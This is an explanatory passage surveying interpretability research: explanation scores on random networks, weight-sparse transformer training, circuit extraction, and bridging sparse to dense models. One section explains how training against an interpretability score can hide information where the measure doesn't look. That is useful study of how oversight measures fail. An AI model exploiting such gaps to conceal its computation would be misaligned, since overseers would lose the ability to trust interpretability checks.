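| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, since the difference disappeared when people had already considered the apartment or been warned. In the first two experiments, people also made the largest simulation errors with the clear eight-input model, which displayed the most information.

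The participants were members of the public using a simple formula in one domain, so the results are weak evidence about a researcher who spends days on a circuit. They do show that people can predict a model's output without knowing when to overrule it. The visible formula also helped the researchers, who designed the overpriced apartment after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. Finding failures this way is closer to what people want from a readable language model than using a model to estimate prices.

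### High scores on untrained networks

One check on any score is to compute it for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did this by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several random versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another randomized all the weights except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

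Descriptions of 100 entries sampled from each SAE were scored with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

A random network can score well because the text passing through it already has structure. Most words are rare, and fixed random weights turn the same word into similar activations. An SAE can therefore find an entry that is active only on "Tuesday", which "the word Tuesday" describes perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. The explanation score did not reflect this difference.

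A high score on an untrained network therefore means that the score measures whether a unit is easy to describe, whether or not training shaped it. The descriptions may be correct, and trained models may contain much better features, as Heap and colleagues stress, but only the margin over the untrained network is evidence of learned features. If a trained network scored 0.85 and a random one 0.80 (invented figures), that margin would be 0.05. For a network built to be readable, the right comparison is the same architecture, with the same constraint, before training.

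The MIS also needs this control. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) also found high scores in pruned networks with an accuracy of about 0.1%.

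### When training targets the measure

Zimmermann and colleagues hope for a version of the MIS that engineers can use directly in training. The objective might then be

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{score})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the score matters. The difficulty is that every score examines only part of what a network does. In an ordinary network, that part may be a fair sample of the rest, because training has no reason to treat it differently. Under this objective, training favours any change that raises the score without hurting performance. Making the network more readable is one such change, and moving the confusing information somewhere the score doesn't examine is another. The network still needs the information to keep its task loss low, so the second change is often easier.

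Training can lower a penalty on the size of activations without changing which inputs a neuron responds to. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so training can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100. The neuron's contribution to the penalty falls by 99%, but it responds to the same inputs and the network's outputs don't change.

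Other measures have similar gaps. If a unit responded strongly to dogs and weakly to a dozen unrelated things, a score based on its strongest activations would miss the weak responses, even if later layers amplified them. Korznikov and colleagues note that SoLU, the activation function that Jermyn's team abandoned, can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them. Counting edges ignores how much information each edge carries, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that some features in their sparse models carried information in their magnitude as well as in whether they were on. In the designs with a bypass that the survey by Gao and colleagues counts as built-in, information can travel around the named concepts or leak through the concept units. None of these researchers trained a network on an interpretability score, so these cases show where information could go, but not how often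 training would move it there.

It is best to judge a network's interpretability by something its training didn't target. For a model trained to have few nonzero weights, the number of edges in its circuits is close to the training target, so a low count is weaker evidence of interpretability than a successful test of what the nodes mean. Another check is to ablate everything outside the readable part. If the network still performs well, it didn't need information from elsewhere for that task.

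### What counts as the price

The cost of readability depends on which dense model serves as the comparison. Take an invented readable model with 1 billion weights, of which 10 million are nonzero. It has a loss of 3.0, and its training took 200 units of compute. The dense models in this table are invented too:

| What is equal | Dense model | Its loss | Apparent price of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
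| Nonzero weights | 10 million weights, 1 unit of compute | 3.1 | None, since the readable model is better by 0.1 |
| Total weights | 1 billion weights, 100 units | 2.4 | 0.6 in loss |
| Loss | 20 million weights, 2 units | 3.0 | 100 times the compute |
| Training compute | 2 billion weights, 200 units | 2.3 | 0.7 in loss |

The readable model is the same in every row. For sparse networks, "equal parameters" can mean equal nonzero weights or equal total weights, and the choice here can make readability appear to reduce performance greatly or not at all. Matching the nonzero weights shows how well a model performs with a given number of connections, which matters to someone who has to trace them. Matching the total shows how much the constraint reduces performance in a network of fixed size. Neither comparison measures the resources needed for training.

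Comparing models at equal training compute is right for someone with a fixed budget who is deciding which model to train. Comparing them at equal loss shows how much more compute is needed to reach a required level of performance. The last two rows of the table describe the same gap, because raising a dense model's compute from 2 to 200 units lowers its loss by 0.7. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that their real sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability.

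Equal loss is also the fairest basis for comparing interpretability scores, since a weaker model might be easier to read only because it does less. Models with the same average loss could still be good at different things. Gao and colleagues checked this and found that their sparse and dense models mostly had difficulty with the same tokens.

A single comparison may not show what made a model readable. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model of equal loss, but the sparse model's MLP layers were eight times as wide, which could have explained its better score. They also tested a dense model of the same width as the sparse one. It scored 0.667, against 0.866 for the sparse model, and they concluded that sparsity was responsible.

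Researchers who can train many models can compare methods by their capability-interpretability frontiers. A method's frontier is the best interpretability score it reaches at each level of performance, for a given model size. Trading performance for interpretability only moves a model along the frontier. An improved method shifts the frontier, so that models are more interpretable at the same loss, though it may need more compute.

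## Training with most weights set to zero

Training a sparse network means choosing its connections as well as their values. Jermyn and colleagues fixed the connections at random, so training chose only the values. Gradient descent is badly suited to choosing connections. Lowering a weight from 0.31 to 0.30 leaves the number of nonzero weights unchanged, so gradients can't reduce that number directly. Trying every possible set of connections isn't feasible either, because a network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ of them.

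### Penalties, gates and cuts

A common substitute is the L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the weights instead of their number:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The L1 penalty pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force. Weights that contribute little end up at zero, but useful weights shrink too. Suppose $w^*$ is the best value of a weight for the task, and moving it to $w$ raises the task loss by $\frac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the L1 penalty turns a weight of 0.4 into 0 and a weight of 3 into 2.5. An L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each nonzero weight, can remove the small weight without shrinking the large one. If that amount is 0.125, the weight of 0.4 still becomes 0, since keeping it lowers the task loss by only 0.08, but the weight of 3 doesn't change.

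Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, found a way to train with an L0 penalty. They multiply each weight by a random gate $z_j$ and let gradient descent adjust the probability that the gate is open. To sample a gate, they draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha_j}{\beta}\right), \qquad z_j = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

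The constants $\gamma < 0$ and $\zeta > 1$ stretch the output of $\sigma$ slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the last step cuts off whatever sticks out. The gate can therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1, yet it still varies smoothly in between, so gradients can pass through it. Training learns $\log\alpha_j$, which sets how often the gate is open, and the penalty is the expected number of open gates:

$$\lambda\sum_j P(z_j \neq 0) = \lambda\sum_j \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

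With $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a gate with $\log\alpha_j = 0$ is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and in between in the rest. If training lowers $\log\alpha_j$ to −3, the gate is nonzero in only 14% of draws. After training, a formula without noise replaces the random draw and sets this gate permanently to 0. In their experiments, Louizos and colleagues gave one gate to each neuron instead of each weight, because removing whole neurons saves computation on ordinary hardware.

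The third method, top-k, keeps the $k$ weights with the largest absolute values after every update and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of nonzero weights exactly and needs no penalty, whereas the other methods reach the desired number only with the right penalty strength. Its weakness is that a weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance, since a small weight on a large activation can matter more than a large weight on a small activation.

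Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared gates with top-k on a toy language-modelling task. Under a strong penalty, the gates often closed for every weight, which stopped the network from learning. The team therefore started training with a random set of gates open and set a minimum value for the penalty, but the gates still gave a slightly higher loss than top-k at every level of sparsity. The team notes that this result agrees with *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which tested such techniques on machine translation.

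### One update on a small matrix

Take a layer with three inputs and three neurons, and let $k = 3$. Each row contains one neuron's incoming weights, and the second matrix is the change proposed by the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 0.05 & 0.02\\ 0.3 & 0.1 & -0.04\\ 0.01 & -0.06 & -0.05\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.05 & 0.02\\ 0.3 & -0.4 & -0.04\\ 0.01 & -0.06 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}$$

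Weights at zero get updates too. The gradient of a weight is the activation of its input multiplied by the error signal of its neuron, and neither of these is zero just because the weight is. The three largest entries are now 0.7, −0.4 and 0.3, so the cut leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0 & 0\\ 0.3 & -0.4 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second neuron has gained a connection to the first input. The third neuron has lost its only connection, so its output no longer depends on its inputs. Researchers call such a neuron dead. A rule that every neuron must keep at least one weight would have kept the 0.15 weight.

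A connection at zero can only enter the network if a single update takes its weight past the smallest surviving weight. If the update falls short, the weight goes back to zero and has to start again. AdamW, the optimiser OpenAI used, partly makes up for this by keeping a running average of every weight's recent gradients, including those of weights at zero. A connection that would consistently help therefore gets larger updates than one whose gradient keeps changing sign.

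### OpenAI's training method

The OpenAI models have nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels, and they process 256 tokens at a time. OpenAI trained them on Python code written by its larger models. Of this code, 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

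Each training step works as follows:

1. The program computes gradients for all the weights, limits their overall size and applies an AdamW update.
2. In every weight matrix, it keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. It spares an entry if the cut would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights.
3. It lowers the number of entries allowed in the next step, until the network reaches its final sparsity halfway through training.

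This gradual thinning is called annealing. The number of nonzero weights falls linearly, so a network being reduced to 1 in 1,000 of its weights still has about half of them after a quarter of training and about a tenth after 45%. Between 45% and 50%, it loses 99% of the weights that remain.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser networks need a higher learning rate, so they multiply the usual schedule by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. A thousandfold drop in the number of nonzero weights raises this factor about 32-fold, with most of the rise just before the halfway point of training. They don't explain why the higher rate helps. One plausible reason is that when most weights are set to zero, the remaining ones tend to be large, so a new connection needs a large step to displace one of them.

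Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average, so a vector such as (3, 0, 0) becomes (2, −1, −1) before rescaling and loses its zeros. To preserve zeros, the sparse models use RMSNorm, which only divides. At various points in each layer, they also apply a function called AbsTopK, which keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

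The models also contain one dense component, a bigram table that holds a number for every pair of tokens and adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret as roughly how likely one token is to follow another. The table stores these frequencies so the sparse weights don't need to memorise them.

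Gao and colleagues tested most of these choices by changing one at a time:

| Choice | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| Annealing over the first half of training | Lowered the loss substantially; the largest and sparsest models did better with 80% |
| Learning rate scaled by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$ | Annealing gave no benefit without it |
| Limit on gradient size | Essential for stable training |
| Gradual rise of the learning rate at the start | Critical for stability at high learning rates |
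| At least four weights per neuron | Raised the loss, with an unclear effect on interpretability |
| AbsTopK at one in four | Some activation sparsity improved the frontier, but too much made it worse |
| Bigram table | Lowered the loss |
| No information about token positions | Roughly neutral for the loss |

Many of these tests measured only the loss, and Gao and colleagues warn that results from different tests are hard to compare because the settings varied slightly. They say they might drop the four-weight minimum, since it may keep useless neurons alive and make a random sample of neurons look less readable than it should. They also found a bug that made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps instead of gradually, but left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

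The method still seems to be a collection of techniques that worked in practice, and the same settings may not work for a much larger model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the main limitations of weight-sparse training.

### Sparsity, width and longer training

The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is relative to dense models. Among sparse models of the same total size, lowering $L_0$ makes a model more interpretable but less capable. Widening a model at a fixed $L_0$ improves both capability and interpretability. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

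Gao and colleagues report that training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but, unlike adding width, generally made the circuits larger. They don't explain why, but perhaps a network that has learned more about Python has to use the same few connections for more purposes. Anyone who wants a more readable model should probably put extra compute into a wider network first.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the strength of a node's activation matters, by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measuring how much the task loss rose. If strength matters, an explanation such as "this channel is active inside a quoted string" doesn't account for everything the channel does. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, sparser models (those with lower $L_0$) generally did worse on this test, even though their circuits tended to be smaller. With fewer connections,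 a model may have to pack more information into the strength of each activation. Increasing the total size at a fixed $L_0$, by making the model wider, tended to improve both measures.

An independent replication supports the main result with some reservations. In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models on simple English stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the two tasks that involved matching pronouns to names. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori mainly criticizes how circuits are extracted, not how the models are trained.

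### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a test that doesn't depend on circuit size. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they asked whether one short description is enough to tell a person when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a small Python function meant to pick out such places. For example, a function might check whether the current token is a number.

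To score the function, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the function applies and measured how much of the increase in loss this undid. They then repeated the measurement with the weight restored only where the function doesn't apply. A weight passes if the first restoration undoes at least 75% of the increase, the second undoes at most 25%, and the function applies to no more than half of all positions. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, that restoring it where the function applies undoes 0.0008 of this, and that restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.0002 (invented figures). The two restorations undo 80% and 20% of the increase, so the weight meets both thresholds.

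They sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers and credited a description only if it held up reliably across ten pieces of unseen text:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Drori's pair is the best comparison, because the two models share an architecture and training text. The gap between them is large, but part of it may come from the difficulty of measuring dense models. A dense network spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure reliably. But the sparse models kept their advantage among weights with effects of similar size, so measurement difficulty can't explain the whole gap.

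Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test, though about a quarter of those with the largest effects passed. A weight that failed could still have a meaning that takes more than one short description. For the weights that passed, the descriptions explain when they matter but not what they do in those cases. Much of what these small models do therefore remains unexplained.

### Why sparse models cost so much

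Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, and most of the extra compute goes to multiplying by zero. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the computer treats the matrix as dense, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted this way.

Skipping the zero weights is hard on a graphics processor (GPU). Most of a GPU's speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The chip copies a contiguous block from its main memory and multiplies all of it. Top-k leaves the nonzero weights scattered. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries, so if 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero and they were evenly spread, each block would contain about 33 of them. Almost no block would be empty, so the GPU would have to process nearly every block.

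A GPU's general-purpose units can handle scattered weights individually, but they are much slower than its tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second at half precision, and the general-purpose units perform about 60 trillion. The general-purpose units would therefore have to skip about 94% of the arithmetic to break even, and looking up scattered weights takes additional time. Gao and colleagues found these units faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero, even a perfect program would run about 60 times faster than the dense calculation, rather than 1,000 times.

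Recent GPUs can also speed up the multiplication when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The speedup is at most twofold, even if many more of the weights are zero, and OpenAI's gains were generally smaller.

Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Each layer needs three large matrix multiplications per step: one to compute its outputs, one to pass the error signal back to its inputs, and one to compute the gradients of its weights. Only the first two involve the sparse weights. The third multiplies activations by error signals, and both are mostly dense. Even if the first two took no time, the third would still take a third of the original multiplication time, so training could become at most about three times faster.

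The program has to compute every weight gradient to find out which weights will be among the largest, even though it uses only a few of the gradients. It also has to store AdamW's running averages for all the weights, which takes memory. When Gao and colleagues kept the averages only for the most important weights, the loss was worse. Annealing adds computation because the network starts dense, although they reached a similar loss with schedules that thinned it within the first few steps. Many neurons also die during training, which wastes part of the network's width.

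Some of this inefficiency is fixable. Drori's version of the training code runs about three times faster than the one OpenAI released, and Gao and colleagues think that better software and optimisers could improve efficiency much further. They don't expect sparse training to become as efficient as dense training, because even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place. In announcing the work, Gao wrote that the inefficiency makes it unlikely that anyone will ever use this method to train frontier models directly.

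### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Even if sparse frontier models are too expensive to run, a sparse model might still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this by training the two to correspond layer by layer. They placed "bridges" between the models. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's residual stream at layer $i$ into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts it back.

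In addition to the usual language-modelling loss, training uses three terms. The first requires the bridges to translate accurately. Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the activations of the dense and sparse models, and NMSE the squared error relative to the size of the target:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

The other two terms test the translation in use. The program runs the dense model up to layer $i$, crosses the bridge and finishes in the sparse model. It also does the opposite, starting in the sparse model and finishing in the dense one. Writing $S_i$ and $D_i$ for the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models, and $y^d$ for the dense model's normal prediction, the terms are

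$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Ideally, a path could switch models any number of times and still give the same prediction. A model with 4 layers has 8 blocks (4 attention and 4 MLP), which give 256 possible paths, and training on all of them would take a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues trained only on paths that switch once.

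They tested the bridges with two steering experiments on a 4-layer dense model. For the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark, they found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote and computed the change needed to make the channel's activation match its value for a single quote. The bridge converted this into a change in the dense model's activations. As they increased the strength of that change, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

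The second experiment used another sparse model bridged to the same dense one. One channel in this sparse model is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which normally end in a colon in Python. Gao and colleagues took a line ending in "return True" and set the channel to the value it has after "while True". The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker.

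These results show that a direction found in the sparse model can control the matching behaviour of the dense one. They aren't evidence that the dense model computes the quote type with the same circuit, since changing its activations could have this effect whatever circuit produced them. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary. A bridge also reintroduces the reconstruction error that built-in methods are supposed to avoid.

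### Settling for a smaller target

To work within the inefficiency of sparse training, Gao and colleagues also propose building a series of interpretable "model organisms", small models that researchers study to learn about larger ones. They aim to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Gao thinks fully understanding such a model could greatly help towards a general theory of cognition.

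The plan depends on sparse and dense models using similar circuits, so that a pattern found in one is worth looking for in the other. So far the evidence for this is indirect. The losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. But the losses could correlate even if the circuits were different, because some tokens are hard to predict.

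The other proposal is to explain only part of a frontier model. Researchers could train a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and use the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. This would save compute, but the behaviour might still be complicated. In a comment on the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles. Those circuits presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede that circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, and that people might need automated tools to understand them.

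### Making an existing model sparse

To avoid the inefficiency of training sparse models, OpenAI suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Some recent work combines the two approaches by making a model sparse after its ordinary training.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Between $A$ and $B$ lies a row of new units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An algorithm chooses the nonzero entries so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as $W$ on a small sample of text:

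$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K$$

Here $h$ is an input to the layer and $K$ is the number of nonzero entries allowed. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. They then trained the values of the nonzero entries a little further, without changing their positions, and the loss fell to 3.44. They also used OpenAI's approach to train a model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and it reached 3.45. The factorisation and extra training used 20.6 million tokens, about 0.7% of the 2.9 billion used to train the model from scratch.

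That comparison leaves out the text that GPT-2 had already learned from, so it shows only how much additional training it takes to convert an existing model into a sparse one. The converted model is also much denser than OpenAI's, with about 1 nonzero weight for every 3 in the original matrices, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. The experiment doesn't show that conversion would work at that level. On two of four tasks, the circuits of the converted model and the model trained from scratch were about equally good. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit harmed the converted model's performance but did little or no harm to that of the model trained from scratch.

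This counts as built-in interpretability if people then run the converted model, because its sparse units compute the output. If they keep running the original GPT-2, the conversion is a post-hoc explanation of that model, with some error. Yan and colleagues have also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

Other researchers make attention sparse and leave the weights dense. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, use random gates much like those of Louizos and colleagues. In each attention head, a gate decides whether one token may receive information from another, and it opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head computes from the two tokens. Further training of a finished model then minimises the expected number of open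 gates while holding the loss at a chosen level:

$$\min \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{with} \quad L_{\text{task}} \le \tau$$

$A_l$ is the set of open gates in layer $l$. The pressure towards sparsity increases while the loss is below the target $\tau$ and decreases when the loss is above it. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible attention connections; its target loss was 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with an original 2.25. Both models' final losses were within 0.01 of their targets.

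Top-k would work badly for attention connections, although it beat gates in OpenAI's test on weights. It gives every token the same number of connections. With only 0.22% of connections kept, the average token in GPT-2 has far fewer than one per head, so even $k = 1$ would keep too many.

Task circuits in the sparse-attention models needed up to 4 times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Sparse attention therefore reduces edges much more efficiently than sparse weights do, and Draye and colleagues have shown that it works on a model of useful size. But their edges connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, each of which still contains thousands or millions of dense weights, whereas a node in OpenAI's circuits is a single neuron or channel.

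## Extracting circuits from sparse models and checking them

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared sparse models with between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, which is still far too many for anyone to read. They therefore extract a circuit, the small part of the network that carries out one behaviour, and read only that. This is a kind of pruning used to isolate a computation rather than to compress the model. Whether we can learn anything true about the full model from a circuit depends on the method for choosing what to remove.

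### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues give every node an on-off switch $m_i$, called a mask. If $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training data, the pruned model uses

$$x'_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token. The algorithm leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the numbers $\tau_i$, which it keeps between −1 and 1. It minimises the task loss plus a charge for each node that stays on:

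$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

OpenAI's search for good settings began at $\lambda = 0.0001$. At that value, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.

Gradient descent can't adjust $\tau_i$ directly, because a small change doesn't flip the switch. The algorithm therefore uses a surrogate gradient. It computes the model's output with the real step function, but computes gradients using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. With OpenAI's starting settings, this slope is 0.25 at $\tau_i = 0$ and about 0.20 at either limit. Switches that are off therefore still receive gradients, and the algorithm can restore a node it removed early.

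The surrogate gradient is only an approximation, but Gao and colleagues tried two alternatives and neither worked better. Keeping the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the loss gave much larger circuits at every target loss, and random gates like those of Louizos and colleagues did no better than the switches.

After this training, the program searches for the number of nodes that brings the task loss to exactly 0.15. It also rescales and shifts the model's output scores, because pruned models are often over- or underconfident. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this correction is principled. The results depend heavily on the settings, so an automatic tuner runs the whole procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task. The published circuit is the best result of this search for a small circuit that gets the right answers.

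The 20 Python tasks include telling whether a variable holds a set or a string, and telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues worked through decides whether a string that began with `("` or `('` should end with `")` or `')`. Each of these pairs of characters is a single token in the model's vocabulary. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues show all of them in a diagram. It works as follows:

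1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to the double quote and another to the single quote. Each reads one residual channel, which accounts for two edges.
2. Both neurons write to channel 985, which becomes positive after either kind of quote. They also push channel 460 in opposite directions, so it becomes positive after a double quote and negative after a single one. These are four more edges.
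3. A much later attention head uses channel 985 as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives, and channel 460 as its value, which is the information it passes on. That adds two edges.
4. At the end of the string, the head copies the value from the opening quote into channel 83, through the ninth edge. The sign of channel 83 then determines which closing token becomes more likely.

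The head attends to the opening quote because the last token's query, the number that multiplies every key, is a positive constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and each of the 19 other tokens gets 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the quote receives $e^6/(e^6+19)$, or about 95%, of the attention.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the parts behave this way outside the task. On ordinary training text, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it is so clean, and other nodes in their circuits have more than one meaning. Treating the query as constant is a simplification. Fixing it at one value on all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised it by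 0.000147, so the constant accounts for roughly four-fifths of the query's contribution.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work on single weights provides some independent support. On their test of short descriptions, which has a pass mark of 0.75, the weights through which the two quote neurons read their channels scored at least 0.98. Some of the same neurons' other input weights, which the circuit doesn't use, failed the test.

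### Counting brackets, and a prediction that came true

A second circuit decides whether a list should end with `]` or, if it is nested inside another list, with `]]`. In Gao and colleagues' account, the token `[` activates three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 adds them up to get a value $v$ for each open bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to all $n$ tokens so far. With $b$ open brackets in the text, it writes their average to channel 1249:

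$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j \approx \frac{b\,v}{n}$$

A head in layer 4 turns this signal into a yes-or-no output. It has an attention sink, a learned term in the attention calculation that lets the head attend to nothing in particular. When $d$ is small, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. When $d$ is large enough to outweigh the sink, the head's output makes `]]` more likely.

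The circuit computes an average, but counting brackets requires a sum. It should therefore fail in predictable ways, as in these invented cases with $v = 1$ and a threshold of 0.075:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Signal $d$ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
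| Flat list after a comment containing a stray `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |

Both kinds of error occurred. A stray bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. As Gao and colleagues made nested lists longer, the activation of channel 1249 fell and the unpruned model began to close the lists with a single bracket.

Correctly predicting how the full model fails is better evidence for the circuit than being small. The extraction algorithm selects for small circuits that do well on the task examples, but not for correct predictions of the full model's failures. Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar capability also make mistakes on long lists. That result is harder to interpret, since a dense model might do badly on long lists for other reasons, such as because its training data contained few of them.

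The diagram of the bracket circuit shows only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. For example, the attention heads in layer 3 also write to channel 1249, apparently to amplify what layer 2 wrote. The researchers removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. As a check, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a scaled copy of layer 2's, which raised the loss on general text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

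To show how entangled each circuit is with the rest of the model, Gao and colleagues counted all the edges that touch its main components, including those that the circuit doesn't use:

| Circuit | Main components | Edges touching them | Confidence in the explanation | Could someone trace it without task examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | "Confident" | Probably |
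| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | "Reasonably confident" | Probably not |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | They "believe" it works this way | Perhaps not |

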